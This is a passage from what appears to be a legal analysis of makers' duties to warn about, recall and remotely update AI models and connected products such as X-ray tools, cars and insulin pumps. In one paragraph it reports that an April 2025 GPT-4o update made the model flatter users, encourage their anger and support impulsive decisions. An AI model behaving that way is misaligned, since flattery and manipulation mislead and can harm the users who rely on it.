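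Testing also helps defendants, so Ramakrishnan's worry can be overstated. In the suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, OpenAI pleaded that it tests its models before and after release and updates them based on the results. That is useful evidence of care, though it also gives the family's lawyers reason to ask what the tests found.

### Whom can the maker reach?

The developer of a hosted model can usually email every account holder within the hour, but it may not tell them when the model changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that offer their own models through a network on how well they disclose changes after release. On average, they earned 44% of the available points. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently points to. DeepSeek, for example,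 has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions since May 2024, although its public change log recorded an upgrade.

A pharmacy that uses the general name may therefore not notice that the model behind its chatbot has changed. This makes another part of section 10 easier to satisfy, since the developer can reasonably assume that the pharmacy is unaware of any new risk. But the developer doesn't know who the pharmacy's customers are, so it has to rely on the pharmacy to warn the people taking the medicine.

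The developer of an open-weight model may have no record of who downloaded it, and users can pass copies on or build them into other products. The developer can post a notice on the download page and alert the press, much as the Restatement's comments suggest for sellers without sales records. These steps cost little but reach mainly people who are paying attention. If the danger is that a certain trick defeats the model's safeguards, a detailed notice would also reveal the trick to anyone who wants to misuse the model.

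Smith expects states to differ in how they treat users whom a warning never reaches. Some courts will let the jury decide whether the maker tried hard enough to reach the plaintiff. Others may have the judge decide whether the maker owed that plaintiff a duty.

### What can people do with a warning?

The toddler injured by the robot mower could not have acted on a warning, but her parents could have kept the mower switched off while she played. Warning the user protects a bystander if the user wants to avoid the accident, but is useless if the user means to cause harm. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped the attack. Section 10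 fits this case badly because it concerns dangers in a product, and the useful warning would have been about a person.

Under section 6(d) of the Restatement, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device normally meets its duty by warning health professionals, who can weigh the risk for each patient. It must warn patients itself if it has reason to know that the professionals won't be in a position to reduce the risk. A doctor who hears that the X-ray tool now misses 8% of cases still can't tell which of today's clear scans are wrong. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes a related difficulty for developers of probabilistic systems, who have to disclose uncertainty in their warnings without overstating the risk or making the tool useless. The X-ray warning would be more helpful if it named the affected machines and told hospitals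 to have a doctor reread their scans.

Users who receive a notice with every update may stop reading the notices, but companies have a reason to send many. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* summarises a July 2026 paper in which Geistfeld argues that people who have been adequately warned of a system's inherent dangers do not expect it to eliminate all risk. Under the test he proposes, an accident alone would not prove a malfunction if such a warning had been given. A vague notice shouldn't protect a company in this way. Lanphear, a defence lawyer, expects plaintiffs to challenge the standard statement that a health tool is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" by arguing that the tool's design invites that use.

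### Is the warning worth its cost?

Invented figures can illustrate the cost of a warning in the X-ray example. The 200 hospitals together have 200,000 patients a year with the disease, so a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 8% adds 6,000 misses a year. If 1% of those cause serious injury, the drift injures 60 people a year. Notifying every hospital costs $100,000, or $500 each. If the warning prevented all 60 injuries, it would cost about $1,700 per injury prevented. If it prevented only six, it would cost about $17,000 per injury prevented.

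On these figures, the company clearly should warn. The added risk for each patient with the disease is 3 in 10,000, which is higher than the rate at which Goodyear's wheel rims exploded during tyre changes. Each month of delay leads to about five more injuries.

The sum leaves out the hospitals' response. At an 8% miss rate, the tool misses 16,000 patients a year, and 160 of them are seriously injured, including 100 who would have been injured even without the drift. Suppose doctors working without the tool would miss 10%, and a doctor who rereads the scans that the tool passed would catch 60% of its misses.

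| Hospitals' response | Misses a year | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 16,000 | 160 |
| Stop using the tool | 20,000 | 200 |
| Reread the scans it passed | 6,400 | 64 |

If a warning led every hospital to switch the tool off, 40 more people would be injured than if the company said nothing. Rereading the scans would help a great deal, but it would be expensive. If one scanned patient in 20 has the disease, the hospitals scan four million people a year, and at $10 a scan the extra reading costs nearly $40 million, or roughly $400,000 for each injury avoided. Section 10 weighs the risk against the burden of providing the warning, so the hospitals' $40 million does not obviously count. The expense still matters, because a warning does little good if hospitals can't afford to act on it. The company might do better to correct the model.

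### Would a warning have prevented the injury?

An injured patient must also prove that a warning would have made a difference. Lanphear thinks causation may be the strongest defence for makers of AI health tools, since they can point to a patient's existing illness, other sources of advice or failure to see a doctor.

Some courts presume that the recipient would have heeded an adequate warning. Ramakrishnan, citing *Payne v. Soft Sheen Products*, a 1985 decision from the District of Columbia, explains that this presumption lets a plaintiff reach the jury with fairly weak evidence. The X-ray company could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the hospital had ignored its earlier notices.

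Even with the presumption, a patient may still be unable to prove causation. Of every 16 misses, ten would have happened at the old miss rate and six result from the drift. If heeding the warning would only have restored the old rate, the chance that it would have saved any particular patient is 37.5%, which falls short of the usual standard of more likely than not. This difficulty underlies Geistfeld's comparison with drugs. He warns that if nobody can ever prove causation, the maker in effect owes no duty, though he doesn't think courts should simply excuse plaintiffs from proving it. Ramakrishnan points to a 1998 federal appeals decision, *Zuchowicz v. United States*, as one way to address this. If conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

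The patient's claim is stronger if a warning would have led the hospital to reread the scans. A second reader who catches 60% of the tool's misses would probably have caught hers, whether or not the drift caused the miss. Her case may therefore depend on what instructions a proper warning would have included.

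## Recall, and whether makers must send safety updates

The maker of the X-ray tool might be able to correct its model at all 200 hospitals overnight, which would help patients more than a letter asking doctors to reread their scans. Section 11 does not oblige it to do so unless a government order requires a recall or the company has already begun one. But one of the main reasons for the rule was the expense of finding and working on each machine, which a remote repair avoids.

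### The argument from control

Smith thinks connected products could lead courts to recognise a duty to update, his term for a post-sale duty to recall or retrofit. He accepts that courts have nearly always refused to recognise one. But a company that can still rewrite or disable a product, or that dictates through a licence how customers use it, has kept much of the control that the law assumes it gives up at the sale. The law professor Richard Epstein once objected that product liability shifts responsibility from the person who has the product to a company with less control over its safety. Smith suggests that this objection is weaker when the manufacturer stays in control.

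The main precedents for such a duty come from aviation. In June 1956 a propeller on a Venezuelan airliner began to spin too fast over the Atlantic. The pilot could not feather it (turn its blades parallel to the airflow to slow it down), and the aircraft caught fire and crashed off New Jersey, killing everyone on board. The trial evidence included 79 earlier cases of the same problem, and in 73 of them the propeller would not feather. The manufacturer, United Aircraft, had developed a device to limit the problem on another Lockheed airliner but not on this one. In *Noel v. United Aircraft Corporation* (1964), Judge Kalodner upheld a finding that the company was negligent because it had a "continuing duty to improve" the propeller system.

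The duty in *Noel* goes beyond sending out a finished repair, since United Aircraft still had to adapt the device to this aircraft. But its legal basis is thin, because Kalodner relied mainly on *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), which concerns whether a manufacturer owes care to people who did not buy from it directly, not what it owes after a sale.

The other two cases are *Braniff Airways v. Curtiss-Wright* (1969) and *Bell Helicopter v. Bradshaw* (1979). In *Braniff*, a federal appeals court said that an engine maker that discovers a dangerous design defect must fix it or, if it cannot fix it completely, warn users how to reduce the danger. In *Bell*, a Texas appeals court held that a company that had taken on the job of replacing an older tail rotor system had to use reasonable means to finish the job. Smith notes that aircraft makers have an unusually close relationship with their customers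 because they routinely advise them on maintenance and overhaul for years after a sale. These cases have had little influence outside aviation. Bexis cites a 2021 federal decision that Texas law still imposes no general duty to retrofit or recall.

In 1986, a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal, crushed Michael Gregory's thumb. The machine had been built in 1964. A jury awarded him $1 million after the trial judge told jurors that a manufacturer who learns of a design defect after the sale must take reasonable steps to correct it. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (1995), Justice Riley of Michigan's Supreme Court rejected that instruction and described the aviation cases as extraordinary. But Riley noted that courts had made exceptions when a manufacturer took on the duty itself or had a "special, controlling relationship" with the machine's owner. Similar exceptions may therefore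 still be possible in Michigan.

Gregory argued unsuccessfully that the manufacturer had taken on the duty, partly because it had made two service calls to his employer. A carmaker that receives data from a car every day and can change its braking overnight has much more control over the car than that manufacturer had over its product.

The exception may still not help someone injured because of drift. Riley wrote that a manufacturer has no continuing duty of any kind unless the product was defective when it was made, and the X-ray tool was sound until the hospitals changed their machines. Riley also reasoned that a recall duty is unnecessary because anyone who proves a design defect can already recover in full, and Justice Levin, dissenting in part in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc*, agreed. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because the tool had no defect at the start and the patient therefore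 has no design claim. Michigan may also deny her a claim for the maker's failure to repair the tool.

### Applying Richmond's requirements

Douglas Richmond, who opposes a duty to update, concluded from the cases that courts should impose one only if three requirements are met. According to Smith, these are that the danger is so extraordinary that a warning will not protect people, that the manufacturer can identify and locate the owners or users, and that it can regain control of the product.

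A connected car can meet all three. Suppose a carmaker learns that its driving software brakes too late for cyclists. A cyclist can't act on a letter sent to the car's owner, so a warning gives her little protection. The carmaker knows which cars run the software and can send them a correction. The case is harder if the owner refuses the update, because the carmaker can then regain control only by overriding the owner's choice or disabling the feature.

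The developer of a hosted model still controls it after sale. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommends lethal doses, the developer can correct the model on its own servers without knowing who the pharmacy's customers are. But the pharmacy may have chosen a fixed, dated version so that its chatbot would not change without notice. To correct the fault, the developer would have to alter a version it had promised not to change, or withdraw it and force the pharmacy to test another. A risk of lethal doses would justify that disruption, but a minor fault probably would not.

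The developer of an open-weight model can publish corrected weights, but it can't make anyone install them and may not know who has the old ones. It therefore doesn't meet Richmond's requirement of control, and probably doesn't meet the requirement that it can locate users. However, companies that run open-weight models on their own servers for paying customers can replace the faulty copy, so a duty based on control would fit them better than it fits the developer.

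### Cost and incentives

An update may be expensive to develop even if it costs almost nothing to send, because a developer that retrains a model to correct one fault has to check that it has not introduced others. In *Modelski v. Navistar* (1999), an Illinois appeals court objected that a duty to recall and retrofit would make manufacturers guarantee that old products always met current safety standards. A duty of reasonable care need not go that far, since it could require a company to correct late braking without requiring it to send every car its newest driving software.

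It is harder to decide when the duty should end. If cars stay on the road for 20 years, a carmaker might have to keep engineers and test vehicles for software it stopped selling long ago. Peck describes how Microsoft closed its ebook business in 2019, deleted the books from customers' devices and refunded their money, but an insulin pump maker could not safely leave the market that way.

A duty based on control might also extend to emergencies that the product did not cause. Tesla temporarily increased some cars' range during Hurricane Dorian, and Peck suggests that a driver stranded in a later disaster could argue that the company had a duty to do it again. Such a duty would discourage companies from helping in the first place. Courts could avoid this problem by limiting the duty to dangers that the product itself creates.

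Smith accepts that a duty to update might discourage companies from making products they can update remotely. He replies that a product that can't be updated may, for that reason, be defective in design when it is sold. This is plausible for a car, because competitors' cars show that remote updates are practical. It is less convincing for an open-weight model, which people often choose because the developer can't change it. Crootof (2019) notes in *The Internet of Torts* that courts rarely accept an alternative design that would turn one product into another. In a 2016 Alabama case, the plaintiffs argued that a smoke alarm with one type of sensor should have had two, and the court decided that an alarm with both would be a different product. The developer of an open-weight model could likewise argue that a model it can recall is a different product.

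### Agencies and juries

Courts often say that agencies are better placed than juries to decide on recalls. Bexis cites *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), in which California's Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of an over-the-counter medicine liable for leaving it on sale. The FDA had considered studies linking the medicine to the alleged risk, called for more research and decided that warnings were enough in the meantime. A jury that demanded a withdrawal would have overridden an agency that had examined the evidence.

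The argument is also fairly strong for cars. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it and repair the cars for free, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can order a recall if the company refuses. The FDA can likewise order the recall of a medical device that is likely to cause serious injury or death. Its definition of a recall includes correcting a device without removing it, so a software update can qualify. But an agency with these powers may not have looked at a particular fault. A court could give weight to an agency's decision, as in *Ramirez*, without treating the lack of one as approval.

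As of December 2026, no U.S. federal agency has a clear power to order the recall of a general chatbot. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's statute covers consumer "articles", a word that fits software poorly. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models, but those cases concerned unfair or deceptive practices, such as misusing customers' photographs. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

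If no agency can order a recall, leaving the decision to agencies means nobody can require one. Sharkey argues that the information that lawsuits uncover is most useful in this situation, before regulators know enough to write rules. This is a good reason to let courts consider a duty to update chatbots. But juries would be no better at weighing the interests of people who are not in court. One jury might find a developer careless because its model answered a medical question, while another might find it careless because the corrected model refused to tell a patient that her symptoms were an emergency. A developer that serves everyone the same model would have trouble satisfying both.

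A Georgia appeals court, also quoted by Bexis, worried that customers would pay through higher prices for the cost of "locating, recalling, and replacing" mass-market products. Remote updates greatly reduce those costs. Courts that keep the traditional rule for hosted models will therefore need to rely more on the cost of developing a safe correction and the difficulty of judging its effects on other users.

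### When an update counts as a recall

Smith calls some over-the-air updates "virtual recalls" and suggests that companies may have to carry them out with reasonable care, as section 11 requires for any recall a company undertakes. He does not think every update is a recall, since section 11's drafters had in mind companies that act just before an official order. On that reasoning, an update that corrects a known danger would probably count as a recall if a regulator could otherwise have required it, while one that adds a new map would not.

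NHTSA's records show that the timing of a recall and a company's words for a repair are poor guides to when its duty of care begins. By the end of December 2024, Waymo had updated its driverless taxis to make them less likely to hit gates and chains. It filed a recall of 1,212 vehicles for the same fault in May 2025, after the repair was complete. If the duty of care had begun only with the filing, it would have covered none of the repair work.

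In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent an update that strengthened the controls meant to keep drivers attentive while using its Autopilot system. In April 2024, after further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. An injured person could use those facts to argue that Tesla had not taken reasonable care in carrying out the recall.

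OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, is harder to classify. By its own account, the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because its formal evaluations and a trial with users looked good. None of the checks it used to approve releases tested specifically for flattery.

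In everyday language, OpenAI recalled the update. But no American agency was about to order it to do so, so the drafters' reason for covering voluntary recalls doesn't apply. Even if a court called it a recall, section 11 would cover only how OpenAI carried out the withdrawal. A user harmed on 26 April would be complaining about the release, and so would need a claim based on the model's design or on careless testing. Neither the car recalls nor OpenAI's withdrawal establishes when an update legally becomes a recall.

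A plaintiff might not need section 11. Under a general negligence rule that Crootof cites, anyone who undertakes a service for another person can be liable for doing it carelessly if that person relies on it and is physically harmed. An injured driver who had kept using a feature because the carmaker said it had fixed the fault could sue under this rule, even if the carmaker never called the update a recall.

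### Updates that cause harm

A company that can repair a product remotely can also damage it. Crootof studies "remote interference," in which a company alters or disables a physical device through an over-the-air update. Some lenders, for example, disable leased cars within days of a missed payment, and cars have reportedly shut down while idling in an intersection.

In *Accountability for the Internet of Torts*, Crootof finds that ordinary product claims fit badly when a company remotely disables a customer's car. The ability to disable the car is deliberate, so it is not a manufacturing defect, and the customer's contract usually discloses it, which weakens a warning claim. Tests for design defects assume that the product stays as the company sold it. Crootof therefore proposes that companies have a duty not to interfere with a device unless doing so is reasonably safe. The duty would be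 stricter when a company acts for its own benefit and might be more lenient when it is genuinely trying to protect users or the public. Crootof also suggests that companies might have to involve the state before repossessing a device remotely, as sometimes happens with physical repossession.

A safety recall can also require a company to disable something people depend on. If an insulin pump starts giving too much insulin, its maker may have to shut it down quickly, but a patient who gets no notice could be left without insulin. Connecticut requires lenders to give at least 15 days' notice before disabling property electronically. Fifteen days would be far too long for a dangerous pump, but a reasonable maker would still alert the patient and explain how to switch to injections.

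Updates that help most people can injure others. In 2017 a bankruptcy court considered a Jeep update that stopped some vehicles from shifting into neutral by themselves but disabled some of their four-wheel-drive functions. According to Crootof, the court noted that the loss of those functions might create a separate claim but did not decide whether it did.

Suppose a carmaker's update reduces crashes into stopped trucks from 10 to 6 per 100 million miles, but also makes cars sometimes brake suddenly for shadows, which causes one crash over the same distance. If 500,000 cars each travel 12,000 miles a year, the update prevents 240 truck crashes and causes 60 shadow crashes annually, so the total falls from 600 to 420. But a driver injured in a shadow crash would not have been hurt that way under the old software.

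If the court treats the update as a new sale, she can bring a design claim, but she must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer overall. The old software does not qualify, because it led to more crashes. She needs evidence of a version that would have kept the improvement without braking for shadows.

She can also claim that the carmaker tested the update carelessly. The overall improvement helps the company's defence, but it doesn't defeat her claim if a day of simulation would have revealed the problem. The company has a stronger defence if finding the problem would have taken two more months, because waiting would have meant 100 truck crashes in that time, while releasing the update meant 60 truck crashes and 10 shadow crashes. A jury could reasonably decide that the company was right to release the update if it watched for new kinds of crash and fixed their causes promptly.

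Crootof also proposes a claim for an "interference defect", which would apply when remote interference makes a device inherently dangerous. She leaves open whether the claimant should have to prove negligence. If not, the injured driver would have a much easier case, but the carmaker might have to pay for 60 shadow crashes after preventing 240 others. A competitor that sent no update could avoid paying for any of its 600 truck crashes if its software was acceptable when sold. Strict liability for harmful updates would therefore give companies a reason not to send helpful ones. A duty to update would reduce this problem, and Crootof describes her proposed duty as the "mirror image" of a duty to update.

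People who sue because a company sent no update would still find it harder to prove their cases. The update would have prevented only four in ten truck crashes, so on that figure alone no victim could show that it would probably have prevented hers. The carmaker's data might solve this. If the car recorded what its sensors detected, an expert could run the recording through the updated software and see whether the car would have braked in time.

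### Planned changes to medical devices

A maker can give the FDA a plan for future changes to a device, which lets the agency review some updates before anyone knows exactly what they will contain. At first, Sharkey explains, the FDA approved only AI devices with locked algorithms. Congress authorised plans for future changes in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A plan must describe how the maker will test the changes, and what their likely benefits and risks are. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can send updates that follow it without a new application.

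For the X-ray tool, a plan could allow the company to retrain the model when hospitals buy new machines, as long as the new version passes specified tests. This weakens the argument that regulatory review makes prompt updates impractical, but the plan doesn't require the company to send an update. Without a plan, a significant change might need new FDA review, and the company could argue that federal law prevented it from correcting the model immediately. It could still tell hospitals about the fault while it waited.

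A plan would also help a jury judge an update that caused harm. Suppose the retrained tool works well on the new machines but starts missing disease in children. If the plan required separate tests on children's scans and the company skipped them, the patient would have strong evidence of carelessness. A company that followed the plan could cite the FDA's review as evidence of care. If *Riegel* applied to the device, the company would probably argue that federal law bars the claim. That argument would be weaker if the company had departed from the plan, because *Riegel* allows state claims based on a violation of federal requirements.
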